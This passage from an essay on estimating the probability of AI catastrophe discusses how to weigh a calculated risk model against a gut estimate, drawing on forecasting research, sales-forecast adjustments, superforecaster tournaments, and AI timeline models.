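Omar could instead treat his gut reaction as a second estimate. Suppose he would have put the probability of a takeover at 30% before doing any calculations. He now has two estimates and needs to decide how much weight to give each.

Lindley and colleagues compare this problem to a surveyor's. Her measured angles and distances never quite fit together, so she adjusts them until they do, changing the least reliable ones most. In one of their examples, somebody puts the chance of a major American energy crisis within ten years at 70%. They also say it would be 50% if effective new solar technology arrived and 80% if it didn't, and that the technology has an even chance of arriving. Those last three answers imply 65%. Treating the three judgements of the crisis as equally reliable, Lindley and colleagues combine them to get 67%. The result is closer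 to 65% than to 70% because the 65% averages two judgements, whose errors partly cancel.

It is better for Omar to work in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p). On this scale, going from 1% to 2% is about as big a change as going from 33% to 50%, since both roughly double the odds. Lindley and colleagues think the size of people's errors is more likely to be constant across probabilities in log-odds than in percentage points, because people err by fewer percentage points when judging probabilities near 0 or 1.

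Let s1 be the typical size of the error in the model-derived estimate, s2 the typical size of the error in the gut estimate, and r the correlation between the two errors. The weight on the gut estimate that makes the combined error smallest is:

w = (s1² − r·s1·s2) / (s1² + s2² − 2r·s1·s2)

The rest of the weight goes on the model. "Error" here means the distance from what Omar would believe if he thought everything through consistently. The formula can't correct his estimate if his considered opinion would also be far from the truth.

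Suppose s1 is 1 and s2 is 1.5. Then there's about a two-in-three chance that Omar's considered opinion is between 1.9% and 12.5% judging by the model alone, or between 9% and 66% judging by his gut alone. The table shows how much the result depends on the correlation.

| Correlation between the errors | Weight on the gut | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 9.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 7.9% |
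| 0.6 | 0.07 | 5.7% |
| 0.67 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 0.8 | −0.24 | 3.1% |

Omar's gut reaction should get nearly a third of the weight if its errors are unrelated to the model's, even though it's much less reliable, but almost none if the correlation between their errors is 0.6. A correlation that high is plausible, because Omar chose the probabilities for his steps after reading the same essays that shaped his gut reaction.

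In the last row, a gut estimate of 30% lowers the combined estimate from 5% to 3.1%. This may look like a mistake, but it follows from the correlation of 0.8, at which Omar's gut tends to make the same errors as his model, only bigger. If his gut estimate is higher than the model's, whatever raised it probably raised the model's estimate too, so the combined estimate goes down. In practice, Omar should be so unsure of the correlation that he'd do better to leave the number at 5%.

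Lindley and colleagues found that correlation usually has little effect on the combined probability. In the energy example, the answer is still 67% when all three errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, but its precision is only 50% better than that of the original 70%, rather than three times as good. The two figures in that example were 70% and 65%, however, so the weights hardly mattered. They matter more for Omar, because the odds implied by his gut are about eight times those implied by his model.

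The formula also assumes that neither estimate is too high or too low on average, which is doubtful for a gut reaction to human extinction. If dread always adds b to the log-odds of Omar's gut estimate, it adds w × b to the log-odds of the combined estimate. If b is 1, he would have said 14% without the dread instead of 30%. The combined estimate would then have been 6.9% instead of 9.1% with a weight of 0.31, and 5.4% instead of 5.7% with a weight of 0.07. If the model has a constant bias, perhaps because it has too many steps, it adds (1 − w) times that bias to the combined estimate.

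Consulting his gut more often wouldn't remove this bias, but it could make his gut look more reliable. If Omar averages his gut estimates over many days, the effects of mood mostly cancel, and s2 might fall from 1.5 to 0.5. With uncorrelated errors, the weight on his gut then rises to 0.8 and the combined estimate to 22%. But the dread affects his gut estimate every day, so 80% of the bias it causes now goes into his answer.

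All the inputs in this example are invented. Nobody has measured s1, s2, r or b for estimates of AI risk, and it's hard to see how anyone could without knowing the right answers. A company that records how its managers adjust sales forecasts could at least compare the original and adjusted forecasts with actual sales.

Lindley and colleagues admit that their inputs are hard to get, and that it remains to be shown whether people can supply them for serious problems. To find the correlation, they suggest asking someone for a range around one estimate, then asking how wide it would be if the other estimate were fixed. If the correlation is 0.6, the second range should be a fifth narrower than the first. Hardly anyone in Omar's position could tell by introspection whether his range of 9% to 66% would shrink by a fifth or not at all, yet his answer would make the difference between 5.7% and 9.1%.

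The formula still helps Omar work out which questions matter. The statistician Leonard Savage observed that when people's opinions conflict, they give up the ones they're less sure of, and complained that his own theory of probability didn't explain what "sure" meant. Omar can now ask how far off each number might be, and whether the same mistake could have affected both.

### What second guesses add

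Researchers have tested whether people can improve an estimate by guessing again and averaging the two guesses. Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people eight questions, then unexpectedly asked the same questions again, either immediately or three weeks later. The average was more accurate than either guess, especially for people who had waited three weeks. Vul and Pashler concluded that a guess is like a random draw from the range of answers a person finds plausible, so a second guess adds some new information.

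In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) tried to make people's second guesses differ more from their first. They asked 101 students at the University of Basel for the dates of forty historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. Half the students later simply guessed again. The others were told to assume that their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether those reasons made it too high or too low, and then guess again.

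| What Herzog and Hertwig averaged with the first guess | Improvement in accuracy | How often the truth fell between the two guesses |
|---|---|---|
| A simple second guess | 0.3 points | 7.9% |
| A second guess after finding reasons the first was wrong | 4.1 points | 13.6% |
| Another student's guess | 7.1 points | 17.6% |

A second guess can help even if it's much worse than the first. Suppose something happened in 1750 and a student first guesses 1780. Averaging in a second guess brings her closer to the right year if that guess is between 1660 and 1780, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. A second guess outside that range makes the average worse than her first guess. Similarly, averaging a model's estimate with a less accurate gut estimate can improve it, as long as the gut estimate is off in the opposite direction by less than three times as much.

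The advantage of looking for reasons may not be real. *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement*, a comment on the study, points out that the study's measure of accuracy depended on how often people gave the same answer twice. The difference between the two groups disappears with measures that don't depend on this. The comment suggests that people sometimes know they can't improve on their first answer, and then change it only if told to.

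The benefit of guessing again can also disappear when people's answers stop varying. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, people estimated how many asterisks they had just seen. After twelve practice rounds with feedback, they were much more accurate, but averaging their own guesses no longer helped because the guesses were too similar, while averaging different people's guesses still helped. Someone who has been saying "10%" at conferences for five years will probably say it again when asked for her gut reaction, though from habit rather than feedback.

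*The Psychology of Second Guesses* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2021) reports the nine experiments most relevant to gut checks, with 8,465 participants in total. In most of them, people guessed what percentage of survey respondents had some habit or preference, such as preferring politics to sports, and then guessed again. Before the second guess, some people also had to say whether their first guess was too high or too low. Someone checking a p(doom) against their gut is answering nearly the same question.

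The question usually did harm. In a laboratory study with 457 people, the average of the two guesses beat the first guess 55% of the time without the question and 49% of the time with it. People who answered it were also less likely to move their second guess in the right direction (54%, compared with 62% for those who didn't). The same happened when people predicted basketball results.

Gaertig and Simmons think that people asked this question adjust their first guess up or down instead of thinking about the problem afresh, as they otherwise would. They often have no idea which direction is right, since they gave the first guess because it seemed best. They also tend to move further from the middle of the scale, so a guess of 42% is more likely to become 38% than it would have been without the question. This usually made the guesses worse, because the true answers in these studies were mostly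 moderate and the first guesses were mostly too extreme already.

The effect reversed for questions with extreme answers, such as what share of respondents had tried bungee jumping (5%) or had a television (95%). On these questions, the average beat the first guess 58% of the time when people had to choose a direction and 53% of the time when they didn't. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people replace "Is it more or less than my guess?" with the easier question "Is it large or small?" Somebody who has guessed that 91% of people own a television thinks "that's a lot of people" and goes higher, which is the correct direction.

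If forecasters do the same with AI risk, someone whose estimate is 5% will think "a takeover is unlikely" and lower it to 2%, while someone at 90% will think "a takeover is likely" and go up to 95%. Both will feel that they have learned something from their gut reaction, though they have only repeated their first opinion. Whether this improves their estimates depends on whether the right answer is extreme, which is what they disagree about.

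Asking people whether 50% was too high or too low didn't do the same harm to their accuracy. The harm seems to come from judging one's own number, so it's probably better to ask "What would I say if I had never seen this estimate?" than "Does this estimate feel too low?"

### What to write down, and in what order

Omar should write down his gut estimate before he sees the model's estimate. If he sees the model's 5% first, anchoring will pull his own towards it, perhaps to 8%. The two numbers will then seem to agree, mostly because the first influenced the second. He should also write down the outcome, the deadline and a range.

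This is impossible for a forecaster who has already read that Carlsmith got 5%. She can wait a few weeks and make a fresh estimate without looking at her notes, though she'll probably remember the number. Asking a friend who has never seen it may work better. In the Basel study, another student's guess helped more than a student's own second guess. *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges* (Ariely, Au and colleagues, 2000) also notes that an average of several people's probabilities is generally better than the individual ones. But if the friend learned everything she knows about AI from the forecaster, their errors will be highly correlated.

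When the two numbers disagree, Omar should look for an input to change before he changes the total. If he remembers a route to takeover that he left out, he can add it with an estimate of how likely it is. Other people can then dispute that estimate, whereas they would have nothing specific to dispute if he raised the total from 5% to 9% because 5% felt wrong. Looking for reasons first also means he doesn't have to decide whether to raise or lower the total before he has a reason to.

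Once a forecaster has changed an input, they shouldn't also average the new total with their old gut estimate. For example, Nadia lowered her total from 14% to 11% because she remembered engineers shutting down misbehaving systems. Her gut estimate of 8% probably came partly from the same memory, so if she now averaged 11% and 8%, she would be counting that evidence twice.

If Omar can't find an input to change, he may still suspect that his gut reaction reflects something his estimate leaves out. Given how little he knows about the correlation, a small adjustment seems easier to defend than a large one, and making none is reasonable too. Moving to 13%, which is halfway between 5% and 30% in log-odds, would be more than the formula supports, because with his error sizes it gives his gut reaction less than half the weight, whatever the correlation.

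Finally, he should report both numbers and any combination of them. For example, he could write, "My steps give 5%. Before I calculated that, I would have said 30%. I'm using 7%." A reader who distrusts gut reactions can use the 5%, and one who thinks Omar has good instincts can give the 30% more weight. If he reports only 7%, a reader who finds that too low may not know he has already raised it, and may raise it again for the same reason.

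Reporting both numbers matters even more when people combine many forecasts. Suppose ten forecasters start from the same published estimate of 5%, adjust it slightly by instinct, and report only the results. Someone who averages those results will think ten people independently arrived at about 6%, when they have counted one model ten times. Reporting both also makes it easier to see why someone changed their mind, which is hard when they publish only a new total, as Carlsmith did.

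## What happens when people overrule their models

If Omar raises his estimate from 5% to 7% because 5% feels too low, he may never learn whether he improved it. Psychologists, army interviewers and sales managers have disagreed with formulas thousands of times and later found out which judgment was right. The formulas were usually at least as accurate, but the exceptions suggest when a forecaster can trust a gut reaction.

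### The professor with the broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl started this line of research with a 1954 book that compared two ways of making predictions about people, such as whether a prisoner will commit another crime. In the clinical method, an expert considers everything known about the person and makes a judgement. In the mechanical method, a formula combines the information in a fixed way, for example by adding points for each previous conviction.

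Meehl also gave the best-known example of when to ignore a formula. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, and then you learn that he has just broken his leg. You would expect him to stay at home. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are too rare for anyone to have included one.

Experts who overrule a formula usually believe they have noticed a decisive fact it leaves out, such as a broken leg, but they seem to believe this too often. Grove and Meehl's 1996 review of 136 studies, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, found that formulas almost always did as well as experts or better. In 2000, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, combined the results of studies on health and behaviour and found that formulas were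 about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while experts did substantially better in only 6% to 16%.

The studies are a good reason to distrust an expert who overrules a well-tested formula because "this patient is different". Researchers build formulas for prisoners or patients from cases whose outcomes they know, and can then test them on new cases. Maria guessed all three of her inputs, and nobody can test the result, so the studies don't give her the same reason to favour her calculated 16% over her lunchtime "two or three percent".

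The broken leg is still a useful standard for Omar. It's a specific fact, the formula clearly leaves it out, and anybody would agree that it matters. If Omar learned that every major government had banned training more capable AI systems and was enforcing the ban, he should lower his 5% estimate straight away, before working out which step to change. His feeling that 5% is too low doesn't meet that standard, because he can't say what he has noticed.

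### Closing your eyes after the scoring

Intuition did much better in a case Daniel Kahneman describes in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. In the mid-1950s, when he was a young lieutenant with a psychology degree, the Israeli army asked him to improve its interviews with new recruits. Interviewers had been talking to each recruit for about twenty minutes and forming a general impression of how well he would do, but these impressions had turned out to be almost useless.

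Kahneman had read Meehl's book. He chose six traits, such as responsibility and sociability, and wrote factual questions about each. Interviewers had to score a trait from one to five before moving to the next. He planned to combine the scores himself, and the interviewers complained that he was turning them into robots. As a compromise, he told them to finish each interview by closing their eyes, imagining the recruit as a soldier and giving him one overall score.

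Some months later, Kahneman compared several hundred soldiers' interview results with their commanding officers' opinions of them. The sum of the six scores predicted the officers' opinions much better than the old impressions had, though still far from perfectly. To his surprise, the score that interviewers gave with their eyes closed did just as well as the sum. He gave the two equal weight in the final rating.

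The interviewers' overall impressions had gone from nearly useless to as good as the formula, apparently because they now collected and scored the evidence first. Kahneman concluded that intuition adds something, but only after that disciplined work. His account doesn't show how much it added. If the interviewers' final score mostly repeated the six scores they had just given, averaging it with their sum would have improved the prediction very little.

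Omar should write down his gut estimate before he sees his model's 5%, because that number would influence his estimate. But the interviewers' intuition was good only after they had scored the traits. He can get most of both benefits by making two gut estimates, one before he starts and one after he has chosen a probability for each step but before he multiplies them and sees the total. The second estimate will draw on his thinking about each step.

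He'd still lack the feedback the army had. Kahneman learned from the officers' opinions that the final score was worth using. If it had been worthless, he would have learned that too and could have dropped it.

### When managers change sales forecasts

Sales managers do something closer to what Omar is doing. A computer predicts next month's sales of each product from past sales, and managers then raise or lower the prediction. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 such forecasts from four companies and reports that raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering it.

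An earlier version of the paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives figures for three of the companies, which made medicines, food and household products. The errors are percentages of actual sales.

| What managers did | Forecasts | Average error before and after | Median error before and after | Changes in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised the forecast | 4,013 | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% | 34.4% |
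| Lowered the forecast | 3,392 | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% | 28.3% |

Lowering forecasts reduced both the median and the average error. Raising them reduced the median error but increased the average, because some of the increases were much too large. Measuring errors as percentages exaggerates this difference a little, because forecasts that are too high can raise the average more than forecasts that are too low. If a company sells 100 boxes, a low forecast can miss by at most 100%, but a high one can miss by 300% or more.

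Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, put the overall benefit of these changes at 3.6 percentage points. They say it would have been over 20 points if the companies had banned managers from raising forecasts. That figure seems to cover only the forecasts that managers lowered. Averaged over all the forecasts in the table, including those the ban would have left unchanged, the improvement would have been about nine points, which is still more than twice what the managers achieved.

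Larger changes were also more likely to be in the right direction. Among increases, 74% of the larger half were in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller half. For reductions, the figures were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin think this is because making a large change takes courage. A manager who doubles a forecast and turns out to be wrong will have to explain herself, so she does it only when she has good information, such as news that a supermarket is about to promote the product. Many of the small changes had little evidence to support them, and some managers seemed to make them just to show they were doing their job.

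Omar can't improve his estimate just by making a bigger change, since the managers' changes helped because of the information behind them. His move from 5% to 7% looks like one of their tweaks, and it will probably do little harm and little good unless he can name something he knows that his model leaves out. Even then, he should be careful, because the managers easily explained every movement in sales, including random ones. It would help him to record his reasons and check which ones hold up. In a survey of forecasters, 69% said their companies did this, but none of the four companies in the study did it effectively.

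The managers made their worst changes in the direction they were hoping for, so the finding about direction doesn't mean that forecasters should prefer to lower their estimates of AI risk. Nadia was hoping for a smaller number because of her job and her mortgage, so she should be most suspicious of a reduction. Someone who has spent years warning about AI, and would look foolish if the risk turned out to be tiny, should be more suspicious of an increase.

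Staff at the fourth company, a retailer, were often estimating how much stock they'd need to avoid running out, which is naturally more than they expected to sell. They called both numbers "forecasts". When they raised forecasts, the average error rose from 32% to 65%, which made their judgement seem the worst of all. People can do the same with p(doom). Someone who raises their estimate from 5% to 10% because "it's better to be too worried than not worried enough" is deciding how careful to be rather than estimating the probability.

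The managers who improved the computer's forecasts probably had information that it lacked. They had also seen many similar products and got the results within weeks. Someone forecasting AI risk may know something that her model leaves out, but she has no similar cases to learn from and won't get the results for decades.

### When forecasters' inputs contradict their conclusions

The 2022 tournament on threats to humanity led to a conflict between direct judgement and a model. The research group Epoch had built a model called the Direct Approach, which estimates when transformative AI will arrive, meaning roughly AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. It does this by estimating how much computing power such a system would need and when developers will be able to afford it. In a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Hadshar replaced three of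 Epoch's inputs with the tournament participants' forecasts.

| | Epoch | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
| Yearly growth in that spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Yearly improvement in algorithms (powers of ten) | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.2 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Model's chance of transformative AI by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
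| Direct judgement of the chance by 2070 | – | 3.75% | 16% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than Epoch assumed. Spending nearly triples in a decade if it grows 11% a year, and increases almost nineteenfold at 34%. But even with the superforecasters' own inputs, the model's probability was about fourteen times the one they stated.

The two figures probably don't describe quite the same event. The survey defined transformative AI as a scenario in which the world economy in some year is more than 15% larger than in any earlier year. The world economy has never come close to growing that fast. The model tracks computing power, not economic growth. Even if developers built an AI system able to transform the economy, laws, distrust or a shortage of power stations could keep growth well below 15%.

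A superforecaster could therefore accept both numbers. If she thinks there's a 53% chance that such a system will exist by 2070, her 3.75% implies about a 7% chance that the system, if it exists, would produce this kind of growth in time. For the experts, the same calculation gives about 25%. The superforecaster can now consider the much narrower question of whether 7% is plausible. If it seems right to her, perhaps because she has studied how slowly factories adopted electricity, she has a reason to keep her 3.75%. If it seems absurdly low, she should raise her 3.75% or reject the model.

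She could reasonably reject the model, because the participants supplied only some of its inputs. Epoch chose the rest, including how much computing power a transformative system would need, and she might think that figure is far too low. Epoch says the model's results don't represent its staff's overall opinion.

The direct judgements aren't very reliable either. In the main part of the tournament, the superforecasters put the chance of growth above 15% by 2100 at 2.75%. In the later survey, they gave a 3.75% chance of what seems to be the same event happening by 2070. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the two answers conflict unless the superforecasters changed their minds in between.

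One of the superforecasters' inputs also looks too low. They expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, less than Epoch's estimate for 2023. Some teams had argued that training costs had not changed for years, or that Meta and Google were cutting budgets. Correcting this input would raise the model's result above 53% and widen the gap.

Neither number should automatically replace the other, but the superforecasters have more to justify. To keep 3.75%, they need either to say which of Epoch's inputs they reject or to defend the 7%. If they can do neither, they should move their direct estimate at least part of the way toward the other number.

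Direct judgement sometimes gives earlier dates for advanced AI than models do. Epoch AI reviewed ten forecasts of transformative or human-level AI, using figures from 2022, and weighted them by how much its staff trusted each one. The combined median date was 2089 for the five models and 2045 for the five judgements. Epoch thinks the people making the judgements used information that the models left out, and probably recent progress in machine learning. The definitions varied here too. A forecaster can't assume that gut estimates are generally more cautious than models, or less, because that depends on the people and the models involved.

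### Adjusting a model you built yourself

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, builds models of AI progress and publishes its members' reasons for departing from them. Its 2025 models predicted when AI systems would be able to program far faster and more cheaply than the best human programmers. The models relied on the "time horizon", the length of task that AI systems can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The research organisation METR had found that this horizon was doubling every few months.

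In one version of the model, the horizon starts at 15 minutes and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, but each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last. A computational physicist who writes as titotal showed in 2025 how much the results depend on this assumption. The doubling times, 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … months, add up to 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, however short it was at the start. When someone ran the simulation from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the median date was still 2035.

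The forecasters had given this kind of curve about a 40% chance of being right. titotal found few arguments for its shape, and drew six curves that arguably fitted the same data. These curves implied dates for superhuman programmers ranging from less than a year away to never. New measurements ought to narrow that range, but METR said in May 2026 that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks.

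Eli Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo admitted several mistakes and paid titotal $500 for finding them. They agreed, for example, that a graph they had published didn't represent the model well. But they defended using judgement where they had no data, since they would otherwise have to leave out things that matter. They also called the model the least bad one available, and said publishing it lets others criticize it. titotal didn't offer a rival model, and recommended plans that would still work if AI turned out very differently from anybody's forecast.

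In the discussion, one reader suspected that the forecasters had chosen the model's details to support their intuitions. Lifland replied that he had tried not to, but had probably done so to some extent. If a forecaster adjusts her inputs until the output looks right, the output will agree with her gut whether or not it is accurate. Readers may then count the model and her opinion as two pieces of evidence when they have only one.

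The project released a new model in December 2025. With Lifland's inputs, its forecast for the arrival of superhuman programmers was up to five years later than the old model's. About two of those years came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less in the meantime. The old model didn't account for discoveries getting harder to make, and it had a bug.

Lifland then moved the new model's median date for the full automation of programming from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. But he thought progress after that point might be faster than the model implied, because it left out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy. He therefore raised the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of automated programming from 43% to 60%.

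Lifland can defend the second adjustment by pointing to what the model leaves out, and someone who disagrees can argue about chip factories. The allowance for unknown mistakes is harder to judge. Lifland says he made a similar allowance for the old model, moving its date from December 2028 to 2030, and that the later date now looks more accurate. But that is partly because his new model agrees with it, and nobody yet knows whether the new model is correct. Unknown mistakes could also have made the date too late instead of too early.

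Kokotajlo noticed that the model conflicted with his own sense that AI systems would automate programming within five years. He thought his intuition was probably wrong, so he mostly followed the model but gave his intuition some weight. He then set his median at 2030, one year later than the model's 2029, to be cautious. These two adjustments were in opposite directions, and a reader who saw only "2030" couldn't have known about either.

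These adjustments were small compared with the effect of some inputs. When Kokotajlo replaced the accelerating curve with a steady one, his model's date moved from 2029 to 2034. When he also assumed that the horizon would keep doubling about every four months, as it seemed to have been doing recently, the date moved back to 2030. In its April 2026 update, the project put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. A forecaster in this position would do better to examine the doubling time than to consider whether 2030 feels too early.

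### Being right about progress

The AI Futures Project, the superforecasters and titotal have conflicting intuitions about AI. In a 2009 paper, Kahneman and Gary Klein, who devised the premortem, agreed that experts' intuition deserves trust only if they work in a field with stable patterns and have had plenty of practice with feedback. How confident experts feel is a poor guide to whether their intuition is reliable. Somebody predicting an AI catastrophe has neither the stable patterns nor the practice with feedback that a chess player has.

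People who forecast AI progress do get some feedback. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating how fast AI is improving. That's a reason to give more weight to people who expected faster progress, at least on what AI systems will be able to do next year.

Finding that a forecaster has underestimated AI progress is much weaker evidence about the risk of catastrophe. Suppose she gives a 40% chance that somebody will build AI systems able to overpower humanity by 2070, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if they do, for an overall risk of 2%. If she then learns that she has been underestimating progress and raises the 40% to 80%, the overall risk doubles to 4%. Even if she became certain that somebody would build these systems, it couldn't rise above 5% unless she also changed her mind about what happens afterwards.

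She might have to revise her 5% estimate too. If she chose it because she expected decades in which to make AI systems safe, faster progress undermines that reason. But if she chose it because she thinks such systems won't want power, her mistake about the speed of progress is almost no evidence about whether she's right. Similarly, someone who has correctly predicted every test score since 2022 still has no track record of predicting whether people can control a system more capable than they are.

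### Checking one guess against another

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anybody's intuition about AI catastrophe deserves weight in policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they say that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. She can base it on similar past events, but nothing resembles human extinction by AI closely enough. She can derive it from a reliable theory, as scientists do for asteroids, using thousands of small impacts to estimate how often large ones happen, but nobody has a theory like that for AI. Or she can rely on her own judgement, which produces what they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". If they're right, checking a numerical estimate of AI risk against a gut reaction compares one guess with another.

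They also argue that a good record on other questions isn't good evidence for the guess. Two forecasters might both know the true probability of every event, but one always reports it while the other never goes below 1%, even for events that are far less likely. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, confidently telling the two forecasters apart with a common scoring rule would take about a hundred million forecasts, so a forecaster could exaggerate every tiny risk and still have a record that looks excellent.

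This calculation depends on the mix of questions, because only one in a hundred is about an event with a probability below 1%. A researcher could instead ask about 300 unrelated events that each have a one-in-a-million chance. Almost certainly none would happen. The forecaster who said 1% each time would have given that result only about a 5% chance, so the evidence would favour her rival by about twenty to one. Researchers can therefore find out who exaggerates tiny risks by asking about many of them. They would still have to assume that someone who is accurate about unrelated rare events is also accurate about AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to doubt.

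The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is that some guesses are better than others, and people can often tell which, even without past cases or a theory. They make this kind of gut check themselves when they compare numbers with their own sense of what is reasonable. They say nobody would take seriously an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years without evidence. They also say that Lina Khan's p(doom) of about 15% is around a thousand times too high for her to call herself an optimist, as she did. That would put the limit for an optimist at about 0.015%.

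A check like this can rule out wildly wrong numbers and show which guess to investigate. The 7% implied by the superforecasters' answers was also a guess, but it was about how quickly the economy would respond to a new technology, and economists have evidence about that. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all this. They object to governments restricting people's freedom based on numbers that the forecasters can't justify, but not to forecasting AI risk as an academic exercise.

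But governments also need a view of the risk to decide to leave AI alone. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers points out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary, or that it would make extinction more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor claim both. They answer part of this objection by saying that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants the restrictions, and that governments should choose policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible. That's sensible where such policies exist. Where they don't, a minister who refuses to write down a probability will still act as if the risk is above or below some level, and her colleagues will find it harder to question that assumption.
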